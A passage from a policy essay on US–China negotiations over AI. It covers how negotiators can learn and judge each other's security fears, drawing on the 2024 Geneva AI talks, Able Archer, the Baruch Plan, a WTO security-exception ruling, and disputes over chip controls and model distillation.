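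Galinsky and colleagues open with a diplomatic case that fits this explanation. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy offered a pledge not to invade Cuba, which let the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claim that he had saved the island. The idea came from Tommy Thompson, an adviser who had lived with Khrushchev and knew what he cared about. Thompson could see the crisis from Khrushchev's side because he had years of information about him. Kennedy also secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, so Thompson's insight was only part of what ended the crisis.

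The participants were students and couples, not diplomats. The students had fixed instructions, a short exercise and nothing at stake, and they could always find a deal if they looked for one, which may not be possible in negotiations on AI. The couples had no reason to lie about their opinions, but a government may exaggerate its fears to win concessions or hide them to avoid looking weak, so asking will probably help diplomats less than it helped the couples. Imagining the other side's views may do more harm, because diplomats usually know their opponents less well than people know their partners. Eyal and colleagues cite earlier competitive negotiations in which people who took an opponent's perspective overestimated how selfish the opponent would be.

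Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments with members of the public in China and the United States, the two countries that matter most here, and found signs of security-dilemma thinking in both. Asking people to consider the other country's view helped less than scholars had hoped, and it could backfire when respondents felt that the other country threatened their identity or goals. A person who already thinks China wants to dominate Asia may imagine that domination in more detail when told to think like a Chinese leader. Ordinary citizens are poor substitutes for trained officials, but officials also start negotiations with firm views about the rival.

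Officials also work in groups, which can make those views harder to change. In another large experiment by Kertzer and colleagues, groups at first judged an adversary to be more resolved than individuals did, and then changed their minds less when they received new information. A delegation that forms its view of the other side's fears before the first meeting may therefore learn little from it.

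### Asking officials and unofficial experts

When a state asks a rival what it fears, the answer will probably be partly a bargaining move. American officials complain that China repeatedly says it is behind and then uses this to get easier terms. The Los Angeles Times gives as examples China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity talks with the Obama administration, and says Washington later decided that the terms of both had hurt American companies. China might exaggerate its lag and its fear even if both are real.

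A government can learn more about another's concerns by offering it a choice between two deals than by asking a general question. Suppose the United States wants to know whether China mainly wants more computing power or mainly fears that a rival will cut off its supply. It could ask whether China would prefer licences for 100,000 chips that Washington could cancel at any time, or licences for 60,000 with delivery guaranteed for five years (the numbers are invented). China would lean towards the first if it mainly wants computing power soon, and towards the second if it fears a cut-off. It could give a false answer, but it might then receive the offer it liked less.

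Track two dialogues are unofficial talks among experts who do not speak for their governments. Because participants cannot commit their governments to anything, they can say that a fear is exaggerated or that an official position is negotiable. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years in one such dialogue on AI and national security.

The newsletter Geopolitechs describes what its author heard in several such discussions in the months before the first official talks in May 2024. American experts mostly wanted to know whether China took the worst risks of advanced AI seriously and would control them to the same standard as the United States. Most Chinese experts were more concerned about China's right to develop AI and how far American export controls would go. Some also thought China already regulated AI more strictly, since its companies had to carry out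 safety evaluations while American companies relied on voluntary commitments. The newsletter adds that China's government and companies had little confidence in Washington's will or ability to regulate. An American delegation could have learned from these discussions what the Chinese side was likely to raise.

Track two talks can mislead because they attract people who already care about the subject. A Chinese scientist who spends a weekend discussing the risk of losing control of AI is probably more worried about it than the average Chinese minister. Some participants also repeat their government's line, and outsiders may find it hard to tell when they are doing so.

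A country that explores another's concerns this way can also give away its own secrets. Guest and Williams (2024) note in *Topics for track IIs* that a participant may reveal how capable their country's AI is to build trust, or may reveal this by accident while discussing something else, such as which research its companies are funding. A rival that learns of a weakness, for example in AI that runs a power grid, could attack it. Guest and Williams therefore recommend subjects that require sharing few secrets, including how to organise safety testing, how each country's rules have worked in practice and how an AI accident might become a catastrophe. Discussing these subjects would still let each side hear what the other worries about.

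### Restating the concern

In *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960), the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport recommended that each side in a dispute restate the other's case until the other side is satisfied with the restatement. This shows that the speaker listened and lets the other side correct mistakes.

A concern that China has voiced in public can serve as an example. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In July 2026 Xi called for AI to remain under human control but opposed "overstretching the national security concept", according to The Korea Times. An American negotiator might try three versions of this concern, all invented here:

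1. China wants the United States to sell it more chips.
2. China fears that the United States will use AI safety to hold back its technology.
3. China fears that if it agrees that a type of AI is dangerous, the United States will cite that agreement to justify new export controls.

The first is only a position. The second expresses a fear, but one too broad to answer. The third suggests something the two governments could negotiate, such as a promise that neither will use statements made in the talks as grounds for trade restrictions. If the Chinese negotiator objects that the third version is too narrow, the American still learns that the concern is broader.

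A negotiator can describe another state's fear without agreeing that it is justified. Writing that China "suffers from" unfair controls concedes that the controls are unfair, while writing that China "fears" them leaves that question open. The other side will often push for wording that makes the concession. It may also accept a flattering description of its concern that is not quite true, so negotiators still have to check the description against its laws, spending and behaviour.

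### Geneva, May 2024

The talks that Biden and Xi had agreed to hold lasted seven hours at a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024, with roughly nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times. Both governments then published readouts, their own summaries of the meeting. The White House readout lists the delegations, and *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) compares the two governments' accounts.

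| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the delegation | The White House's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology | The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Also represented | Commerce Department | Ministries of science and of industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office |
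| Main complaint in the readout | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |

Geopolitechs, which identified the department leading the Chinese delegation, noted that China's arms control department normally handles negotiations on governing AI. It inferred that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relations with Washington, while the Americans saw it as a professional exchange on safety. Singer (2026) puts it more strongly in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writing that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

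Singer's contrast looks too simple given the list in the White House readout. Four of the Chinese bodies deal with technology or industry, although their officials may not have been technical experts. The American list is also ambiguous, because it includes the Commerce Department. Commerce writes export controls, so a Chinese official might have taken its presence as a sign that chips were open for discussion. But it also housed the government's new AI Safety Institute, which was a good reason for it to attend talks on safety.

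The readouts also had audiences at home. The Americans did not say which kinds of misuse they meant, but Geopolitechs thought they probably had in mind surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and that they had to raise these subjects before an election. The White House readout does not mention export controls, so an American who read only that would not have learned that this was the subject Beijing most wanted to discuss. Even officials of the same government can disagree about what happened at a meeting. At the May 2026 Beijing summit, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip controls were "not a major topic of discussion", and a day later Trump at first said the issue "didn't come up", according to Fudan University.

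Two years later, four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Seth Center, the State Department's envoy at the talks, said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese were courteous but chose to "play for geopolitical advantage".

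There are at least three explanations for the Chinese behaviour, and American officials disagree about which is right. One is that the Chinese did not think the danger was urgent. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought they found talk of loss of control abstract because they expected to use AI differently. He told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, accepted the need to cooperate but felt much less urgency than the Americans. A second explanation, which Center and Remler suspect is right, is that the Chinese understood the danger and were bargaining. A third, also from Sullivan, is that they saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

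Each explanation calls for a different response. Technical evidence might persuade people who find the danger abstract, but it would not reassure people who fear a trap. Negotiators who are only bargaining might drop the subject of chips if raising it gained them nothing. Six months later in Lima, Biden and Xi pledged that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This counts against the strongest form of the third explanation, since China accepted a limit that the United States also wanted. It doesn't help us choose between the other two, because a government could make that pledge without fearing runaway AI.

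The named participants who have described the meeting are American, and Center and Remler both want Washington to negotiate warily. No Chinese participant has given a comparable account, so we have to rely on the Chinese readout and unofficial commentary. Neither readout mentions either delegation restating the other's concern and asking whether it had understood. The Americans could have asked whether China would discuss extreme risks if the United States promised not to use the discussion to justify new controls. A yes would have suggested that China feared a trap, while further demands for chips would have suggested that it was bargaining.

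Center says that more Chinese researchers now take AI's risks seriously, that China's leaders discuss them a little more openly, and that having several capable models has made China more confident. Singer adds that Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder called the results similar to his company's. American officials who rely on their impressions from 2024 could misjudge what Chinese negotiators fear now.

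### Able Archer, November 1983

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which commanders practised the procedures for ordering the use of nuclear weapons in a European war. Tensions were already high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, and new American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes were about to arrive in West Germany. NATO did not intend to attack, but it is still disputed whether Soviet leaders thought it might.

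Much of the evidence for Soviet fear comes from Oleg Gordievsky, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, who secretly worked for Britain. He revealed that in 1981 the KGB had begun Operation RYaN, ordering its officers abroad to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, such as lights burning late in government offices. During Able Archer, he said, Moscow sent its stations an urgent and mistaken report that American bases had gone on alert. Soviet forces also put nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert, and documents that the State Department published in 2021 describe preparations in one Soviet air army for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

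In May 1984, American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war, and attributed much of the alarm to propaganda against the new missiles. A presidential advisory board reviewed the evidence in 1990 and sharply disagreed. It thought the agencies had been too confident and that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" without knowing it. Its report stayed secret until 2015.

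Some historians think the later view went too far. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used archives from the former Eastern bloc to argue that Soviet officials knew Able Archer was an exercise and did not come close to starting a war. RYaN is also weaker evidence than it first appears. According to Gordievsky, KGB officers sent in alarming reports that they did not believe because Moscow had asked for them. RYaN is therefore evidence that someone in Moscow was worried enough to look for an attack, but not that the officers expected one. The military alerts are harder to explain as propaganda, since the Soviet Union did not announce them, but armies also raise their readiness as a precaution.

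The evidence best supports the view that some Soviet leaders had a general fear of a surprise attack, and that parts of the armed forces took Able Archer seriously enough to prepare for one. The evidence that the leadership expected an attack that week is much weaker.

President Ronald Reagan began to take the fear seriously before his agencies had agreed on whether it was real. On 18 November, a week after the exercise ended, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that his government ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. He was still unsure the following March, when he asked his ambassador to Moscow whether Soviet leaders feared the United States or were only making propaganda. In June, after reading an intelligence summary of Soviet war preparations, he called the events "really scary". He wrote in his memoirs that he had been surprised to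 learn how many senior Soviet officials were genuinely afraid of America.

Able Archer was probably one of several influences on Reagan. In October 1983 he had watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and it had depressed him. His secretary of state, George Shultz, had been urging him to talk to Moscow since early that year. In January 1984 Reagan gave a conciliatory speech about the two countries' common interest in avoiding war, but his staff had started work on it before Able Archer.

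Reagan could respond to the Soviet fear without knowing how strong it was. Even if it turned out to be mostly propaganda, he would lose little by telling Moscow that he had no plan to attack. But this reassurance could not settle the matter. The American missiles arrived in West Germany that November as planned, Soviet negotiators walked out of the Geneva talks about them, and the two governments did not resume nuclear arms talks until March 1985.

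## Judging whether a stated concern is legitimate

Reagan gave up almost nothing by reassuring Moscow, but most requests in AI talks would require larger concessions. A government asked to share test results, limit a model or lift a chip control needs a way to decide which of the other side's fears justify doing so.

A legitimate concern is a fear that a government really holds, that a state in its place could reasonably hold, and that others can address without denying anyone the same security. A fear can fail on any of these points. A ruler may sincerely believe, without good reason, that foreign satellites cause his country's droughts. A trade ministry may warn of a danger that every expert recognises when it cares only about keeping out imports. A government may have good reason to fear its neighbours but feel safe only once they have disarmed, which would leave them at its mercy.

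### A test in four parts

Negotiators can't see into a foreign cabinet, so they have to judge a fear by what they can observe or ask about.

1. Has the government acted, at some cost to itself, as if it held the fear? One that says it dreads losing control of AI should have made its own companies test for this, or paid for research on it. If it wants only foreigners to bear the cost, it is probably less afraid than it claims.
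2. Can it describe a plausible route to harm? "Foreign dominance of AI" is too vague to check. A claim that a foreign company could cut off the AI service that a country's hospitals rely on, during a dispute over something else, has steps that the other side can examine.
3. Would any remedy actually satisfy it? If the complaint changes each time someone meets it, the government is worried about something it has not mentioned, or wants something other than safety.
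4. Would it accept the same rule for itself? The comparison has to cover what the rule does as well as what it says, because a freeze on new weapons binds everyone equally on paper and suits whoever already has the most.

If a state gives up something it values to guard against a danger, that is evidence that its fear is sincere. The fear is reasonable if the harm could plausibly happen. Negotiators can judge whether the state's proposed remedy would leave others as secure as itself by considering whether it would accept the same rule.

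A negotiator can rarely be certain that a stated fear is real, and how much certainty they need depends on what the other side is asking for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answering a real fear would secure an agreement worth 15 to your side, while answering a false one would gain you nothing. A reassurance that means giving up 2 is worth offering if the chance that the fear is real is above 2 ÷ 15, or 13%. For a concession that means giving up 12, that chance must be above 80%. This calculation understates the case for caution, because a government that wins something by claiming a false fear will probably claim another.

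### A reasonable fear with an unreasonable demand

In the incident-channel example, B could reasonably fear that A would use the warnings to plan cyberattacks, because a description of how an AI agent broke into a power grid also shows how to break into it again. If B therefore demands that only A send warnings, A could compare that demand with other remedies.

| Remedy | Would it end B's fear? | Would B accept the same rule? |
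|---|---|---|
| Only A sends warnings | Yes | No, because B would not agree to be the only sender |
| Both send warnings without technical details | Mostly | Yes |
| Nobody sends warnings | Yes | Yes, but both lose the channel |

A should refuse the demand, but say that it takes the fear seriously and offer warnings without technical details. If it dismissed the fear too, it would lose an agreement that both could accept, and granting the demand because the fear was real would make A less safe than B.

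Governments routinely ask for more than they need, so an excessive demand does not prove that the fear behind it is false. A should grow more doubtful, though, if B rejects one adequate remedy after another without explaining what is missing.

### Undiminished security

Governments have already agreed on a standard for judging remedies. At the UN's first special session on disarmament, in 1978, they accepted in the *Final Document of the Tenth Special Session of the General Assembly* that disarmament should protect every state's right to security and that no state or group should "obtain advantages over others at any stage". The objective at each stage was "undiminished security at the lowest possible level of armaments and military forces". They also wanted verification that satisfied all parties, and a right for every state to join, on an equal footing, in multilateral disarmament talks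 that directly affect its security. The session adopted the document by consensus, according to GAO, the American government's audit office, so both superpowers accepted the wording, although it is not legally binding.

The words "at any stage" matter because a deal that benefits everyone once complete can still be dangerous halfway through. Suppose B first opens its laboratories to A's inspectors, and A then lifts some of its controls.

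| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| After B opens its laboratories | +8 | −10 |
| Change when A lifts its controls | −3 | +15 |
| Completed deal | +5 | +5 |

A and B each gain 5 if they complete the deal. But once B has opened its laboratories, A has 8 and can keep it by stopping there. B therefore has good reason to refuse the deal, and A would be wrong to infer that B has something to hide.

The principle is harder to apply when one side starts ahead. If A counts its lead as part of its security, it can reject any limit that helps B catch up, on the grounds that the limit diminishes A's security. B can reply that a freeze would make its insecurity permanent. The 1978 document gives B some support, because governments also agreed in it that lasting peace could not rest on "doctrines of strategic superiority". But it gives no method for measuring security, so two governments can both endorse it while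 disagreeing about every proposal.

### How a trade panel examined a security claim

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has had to judge security claims. Article XXI of its main treaty on goods allows a member to take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must concern nuclear materials or military supplies, or be "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". A WTO panel first interpreted this exception in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019).

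Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking its goods on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Lorries and trains could no longer cross directly from Ukraine into Russia but had to go through Belarus, under seal, and Russia banned some goods from making the journey. Russia invoked the security exception and argued that the panel could only note this. It did not defend the details of the restrictions.

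The panel first had to decide how much the words "which it considers" leave to a government's own judgment. They might cover only whether an action is necessary, or also what the government's essential security interests are, or even whether there is an emergency. The panel rejected the widest reading. The treaty's list of circumstances is meant to limit governments' discretion, and it would limit nothing if each government could decide for itself whether the list applied. Wars and emergencies are also facts that outsiders can establish. And if a government could escape its obligations simply by declaring an emergency, other members could not rely on those obligations.

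Records from 1947 supported this conclusion. The American delegation, which drafted the exception, had split over whether each state should be the only judge, and some members feared that countries would abuse such a power and wreck the agreement. Its delegate told the other governments that the exception had to allow real security measures without letting countries pass off commercial measures as security measures.

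The panel then asked whether there had been an emergency. It defined one as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state, and said that political or economic disputes alone did not qualify. The panel found that relations between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 met this definition, because the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia. It considered responsibility for the situation irrelevant. Russia had introduced all the restrictions during the emergency, in 2014 and 2016.

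The panel still had to decide whether the restrictions were connected to Russia's security. It took essential security interests to mean protecting a state's territory and people from outside threats and keeping order at home. Each government may generally define its own, but it must do so in good faith and describe them well enough to show that they are genuine. The further the situation is from war, the more detail it must give. Russia had said very little, and to avoid disclosing secrets it had put part of its case as a "hypothetical question" about unrest across a border. The panel found even this "minimally satisfactory", because the emergency was so close to war.

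Good faith also required that the restrictions be a plausible way to protect Russia's security. The panel asked only whether they were too remote from the emergency for anyone to believe Russia had adopted them for that purpose, and decided that they were not. It let Russia judge whether the restrictions were necessary, and Russia won the case.

The requirement that states give more detail the further a claim is from war is useful in AI talks, where most fears are about events that have not happened. A government that fears an AI attack on its power grid should have to explain its concern in more detail than a government whose grid a foreign agent has just broken into.

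The panel's plausibility check is too weak for a negotiator. Ukraine said the 2016 restrictions were retaliation for its trade agreement with the European Union. The panel accepted that they were a direct response to the agreement but called this only part of the explanation. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen, in *Separating the Political from the Economic* (2021), find economic motives behind the restrictions and question whether they were plausible security measures taken in good faith. The panel also did not ask whether milder measures would have protected Russia equally well. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* makes the related point that Article XXI covers when a government may act but leaves open how. A negotiator who uses the panel's method to assess a stated fear therefore still needs something like the 1978 standard to assess the measures taken in response.

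### The objection that each state must judge for itself

The United States, a third party in the case, agreed with Moscow that the panel should not rule on the claim. It first argued that the panel lacked the authority to review the claim. It later accepted that the panel could hear the dispute but said there were no legal criteria for judging what a state considers essential to its security. When WTO members adopted the ruling, an American diplomat called it "unpersuasive", according to the Washington Examiner's *US objects to WTO ruling limiting national security justification for tariffs*.

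The United States had its own tariffs to defend, having taxed imported steel and aluminium in 2018 on grounds of national security, and several countries had complained. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) argued in *United States – Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminum Products* (2019) that the Article XXI exception is self-judging, so no panel can find that a government has invoked it wrongly. In 2022, panels found that the United States had not imposed these tariffs in time of war or other emergency, as Third World Network reports. The USTR (2022) answered that the WTO had no authority to "second-guess" a member on such matters. The United States then appealed to a WTO body that no longer had any judges, which kept the rulings from taking effect. It also said, in a statement reproduced in *National Security Disputes, Non-Violation Nullification or Impairment, and Authoritative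 Interpretations* (2023), that it would ask WTO members to agree on an interpretation of the exception.

A good argument for the American position is that a government may know of a threat from sources it cannot reveal, and its own people suffer if outsiders wrongly dismiss that threat. Many states would refuse to join a treaty that let trade lawyers overrule them on questions of survival. The WTO panel partly addressed this concern by letting Russia judge whether its measures were necessary. *If I were an Appellate Body* (2023) notes that both this panel and a later one, in a case against Saudi Arabia, based their reasoning on good faith, which is a modest demand.

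But the argument concerns what a state may do on its own, and a negotiator usually faces a state that wants someone else to act. China can decide by itself that it fears American chip controls, and can spend its own money on replacing American chips. To get the controls lifted, it has to persuade the United States, which would hardly lift them just because China declared them a threat and refused to discuss the reasons. A government with secret evidence can still explain how the harm would happen without revealing how it learned of it.

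### Why intentions are harder to read in AI

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that states can read each other's intentions more easily when the means of defence differ from the means of attack. A line of forts with fixed guns protects a country but cannot be used to invade another. If such defences work, a state that wants only safety can buy them without frightening anyone, and other governments can recognise its aims by what it buys. They also get early warning of an aggressor, because it has to build different weapons. And they can agree to ban weapons mainly useful for attack.

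The distinction between offensive and defensive weapons is seldom that clear. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that a weapon was offensive or defensive depending on which end of it you were looking at. Aggressors also want defences. Hitler fortified his western border, and in 1936 his foreign minister expected the countries of central Europe to rethink their policies once France could no longer get into Germany. In 1973 Egypt could attack Israel only because anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive, covered its advancing troops. John Simon, the British foreign secretary in the early 1930s, replied to such arguments that some weapons are clearly offensive and others clearly defensive, even if the line between them is blurred.

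AI makes defensive and offensive capabilities even harder to tell apart. A state can use the same program to find and repair flaws in the software of its own power grid or to find and exploit them in another state's. Other states may also get little warning, since a tank force takes years to build, while an army that already has the computers can copy a model in hours.

Some defensive uses of AI could look like preparations to attack. Jervis noted that nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of offence and defence, because a state that could protect its cities from retaliation would be free to strike first. AI that helped a navy find enemy submarines, or made missile defences reliable, would give a state the same freedom, even if its government only wanted to protect its people.

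A government that builds powerful AI for protection may therefore behave much like one that wants dominance. Costly behaviour is then weaker evidence of a government's motives in AI than it was with forts and tanks. Some measures are still clear cases in Simon's sense. A government that gives its rival the fix for a software flaw makes the rival harder to attack, and one that keeps humans in charge of nuclear launches threatens nobody.

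Even when defensive forces can be told apart from offensive ones, a state may struggle to show good intentions. In *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, Montgomery (2006) argues that when defence has the advantage, every state tends to choose defensive forces, so that choice reveals little and a state must make large concessions to prove its motives. He thinks states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only if defence and attack differ and neither has the advantage. His examples are the Anglo-German naval race, Khrushchev's troop cuts and Gorbachev's arms control policies. Nobody yet knows whether AI will favour attack or defence, so negotiators should rely less on what a rival builds and more on whether it can name a satisfactory remedy and would accept the same rule itself.

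### The Baruch Plan, 1946

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Harry Truman, presented the American plan for atomic energy to a UN commission on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or manage uranium mines and dangerous plants everywhere, and no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months of the ban taking effect. Each government would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain in place.

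The dispute involved at least four fears, one American and three Soviet.

| Fear | Behaviour consistent with it | Route to harm |
|---|---|---|
| American: the Soviet Union would build bombs in secret under cover of a treaty | Congress barred the sharing of atomic secrets, even with Britain | Hidden plants in a large, closed country |
| Soviet: the United States would use its monopoly to dictate terms | A crash programme to build a bomb in a ruined country | A threat to bomb Soviet cities, after two attacks on Japan |
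| Soviet: a Western majority would control Soviet industry | Refusal to let an international body own its mines or plants | Votes in an authority where Moscow had few friends |
| Soviet: inspectors would find targets for American bombers | Strict secrecy about military plants, even at home | Maps and surveys reaching the American air force |

All four fears were reasonable, and there is at least some evidence that each was sincere. The American fear was correct, since the Soviet Union already had a secret programme and its spies had obtained atomic secrets. The evidence that the Soviet Union sincerely feared Western control is the weakest, because a state sacrifices little by refusing to give up its mines, but it was clear from the proposal how such control could harm the Soviet Union.

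The demands do much worse, because each side wanted a rule that it would have rejected in the other's position. It is hard to imagine the US Congress letting a body with a pro-Soviet majority take over American uranium mines while Moscow kept the world's only atomic bombs. And if Stalin had been the one with the bombs, he would not have destroyed them within three months on the strength of an American promise.

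Until completed, both plans fail the standard that governments adopted in 1978. Under the American sequence, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet sequence, the United States would have lost its bombs before anyone could check whether others were building them. Smaller steps might have reduced these risks but could not have removed them, because some of what each side had to give up could not be returned. Americans would still have known how to make a bomb after destroying their stock, and the Soviet Union could not have made its plants secret again once inspectors had seen them. AI poses a similar difficulty because researchers will remember how they trained a model even after their company deletes it.

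Perhaps no remedy would have satisfied Stalin. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, before anyone had made him an offer, and he may have wanted his own bomb on any terms. Baruch, the American negotiator, insisted on removing the veto, although Dean Acheson, whose committee had prepared the original scheme, thought this would only provoke a Soviet refusal. On 30 December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American approach, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Moscow later offered to accept some inspection of plants under national control, but Washington thought such inspections would be too easy to evade. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

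### "Legitimate security concerns" as a slogan

Critics object that talk of legitimate concerns mostly serves powerful states. A large country declares a concern, its smaller neighbour is told to respect it, and nobody asks what the neighbour fears. Russia's use of "indivisible security" is the strongest recent evidence for this criticism.

The phrase comes from the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which European governments, including Moscow, endorsed. In a charter signed at Istanbul in 1999, they agreed that no state should strengthen its security at the expense of other states' security. The same passage affirmed every state's right to choose its alliances and ruled out spheres of influence.

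In December 2021, with its troops massing near Ukraine, Russia published two draft treaties that relied on the first of these commitments. They would have barred Ukraine from NATO and made the alliance's older members withdraw their forces from countries that had joined after 1997. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, complained that Western governments quoted only the freedom to choose alliances, but the Russian drafts gave that freedom almost no weight.

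Part of the Russian concern passes the test. Missiles in Ukraine could reach Moscow within minutes, and Russian officials had long argued that American launchers in Romania and Poland could fire cruise missiles as well as interceptors. The United States offered to let Russia check that those sites held no cruise missiles, in return for similar checks in Russia, and to discuss limits on missiles in Ukraine. This offer addressed the stated fear and applied the same rule to both sides. Russia replied that its main demands remained unmet, and invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022.

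The demand about alliances fails. Russia would never have given Ukraine a veto over its own military alliance with Belarus, and Ukraine would have been less secure without allies beside a neighbour that had already seized Crimea. Russia's later behaviour also fits its stated fear poorly. Finland's entry into NATO in April 2023 roughly doubled the alliance's land border with Russia, and Russia responded with threats and new military units but did not attack. Those who take the fear more seriously, such as the political scientist John Mearsheimer, point out that Ukraine matters far more to Moscow than Finland does. That may explain why Russia cared so much, but it doesn't justify a remedy that would have left Ukraine without allies.

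The WTO panel did not consider who had caused the emergency, so Russia could defend itself by citing a conflict it had done much to create. A court may have good reasons to avoid that question, but a negotiator should ask it, because a government that can win concessions by creating a crisis has a reason to create another.

American negotiators will encounter the phrases "indivisible security" and "legitimate security concerns" even if they refuse to use them, because China has made both part of its Global Security Initiative, which Xi announced in April 2022. They can ask which fear the phrase refers to, then write that fear and its remedy into the text instead. A joint statement on AI in which two governments promise to respect each other's "legitimate security concerns" would let either of them bring in any grievance later. A promise that neither will use incident warnings to prepare an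 attack addresses one particular fear, and each government can tell if the other breaks it or asks for more than it covers.

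## What the United States and China fear from each other

American officials mostly fear what China would do with powerful AI, and that China would break any agreement to limit the technology. Chinese officials and scholars mostly fear that the United States will stop China from getting powerful AI. Almost all of these fears pass the test for a legitimate concern at least in part. The remedies the two governments ask for pass it much less often, because most would leave the other side weaker.

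### Chinese military and surveillance use

American officials give military use as a main reason for their chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) said the new rules would "further impair" China's ability to make chips for advanced weapons and AI.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. In a war over Taiwan, American commanders might then have to choose between responding too late and leaving decisions to their own AI systems.

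The controls have been expensive, which suggests that the fear is sincere. China's share of Nvidia's revenue has reportedly fallen from more than 20% to around 5%, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). But Nvidia bore most of that cost, and in 2026 Washington approved sales of up to 75,000 H200s each to about ten Chinese companies, so it probably does not think that every advanced chip would strengthen the Chinese army.

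The United States has chosen to keep China's forces behind, a remedy it would never accept for itself. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September to expand American use of military AI and drones. Both governments could accept the rule that Bessent says their leaders agreed on in Shenzhen, that no major military operation should start without human involvement. But the rule appears in no written statement, and nobody has said which operations are major. A written definition would reduce the American fear a little, and the Chinese army's fear of American drones as well.

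In 2019 the United States put Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese companies on its trade blacklist for their part in monitoring Muslims in Xinjiang. The harm from this surveillance is well documented, but it falls mainly on people in China, so the objection to it concerns human rights rather than American security. Surveillance becomes a security concern when it targets Americans or Chinese dissidents living abroad, and a mutual promise not to monitor people on each other's territory would address that concern.

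### Cyberattacks

Bessent said on 20 November that "any" AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. This is wrong, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's models. He also confused the model with the attacker. Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download, so a criminal in any country can use one in an attack.

Better evidence for the American fear predates these models. In February 2024 American security agencies said that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of energy, water and transport companies, apparently so that they could disrupt services in a crisis. China denies this. More capable AI could help such hackers find and exploit flaws faster than companies can repair them.

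China Books Review's *Before parity* recommends one remedy, a mutual promise not to attack civilian infrastructure. Both governments had already endorsed a UN norm against such attacks in 2015, so repeating it would reassure Washington only if Chinese intrusions then fell. *Before parity* therefore recommends making deeper engagement depend on measurable changes in China's behaviour. The United States also breaks into foreign networks, and China could reasonably ask the Americans for the same evidence of change.

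### Copied models and smuggled chips

Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which is cheaper than training from scratch. In April 2026 the White House science office accused groups based mainly in China of using distillation to copy American models on an "industrial scale". According to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026), Washington has accused half a dozen companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba's AI unit. China's government calls the accusations unfounded. According to the Los Angeles Times, the White House did not claim that Beijing had endorsed the copying.

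American companies lose money if competitors copy their models. The security argument is that the copies keep a model's abilities but lose its safeguards. The science office says the copiers remove the safeguards on purpose. This could plausibly cause harm, but that depends on which abilities are copied, since a copied model that writes good advertisements threatens only a company's profits.

A ban on distilling foreign models would look even-handed but mainly restrain whichever country was behind. A ban on evading a developer's terms of use would be fairer, because it would also protect Chinese companies that sell access to their models. The two governments would still have to agree on what counts as improper copying and how to gather evidence of it.

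American officials fear smuggling only because it weakens the chip controls, but there is good evidence that they take it seriously. They have charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with helping to send restricted chips to China, and he has pleaded not guilty. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using others remotely through Thailand. Moonshot has not responded.

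The United States is entitled to enforce its own export laws, as China does with its controls on minerals. It cannot expect much help from China, because Beijing would be enforcing a restriction that it believes is aimed at China. Legal sales of chips reduce the incentive to smuggle them, so curbing smuggling depends partly on how Washington responds to China's fears about the export controls.

### A deal that only one side keeps

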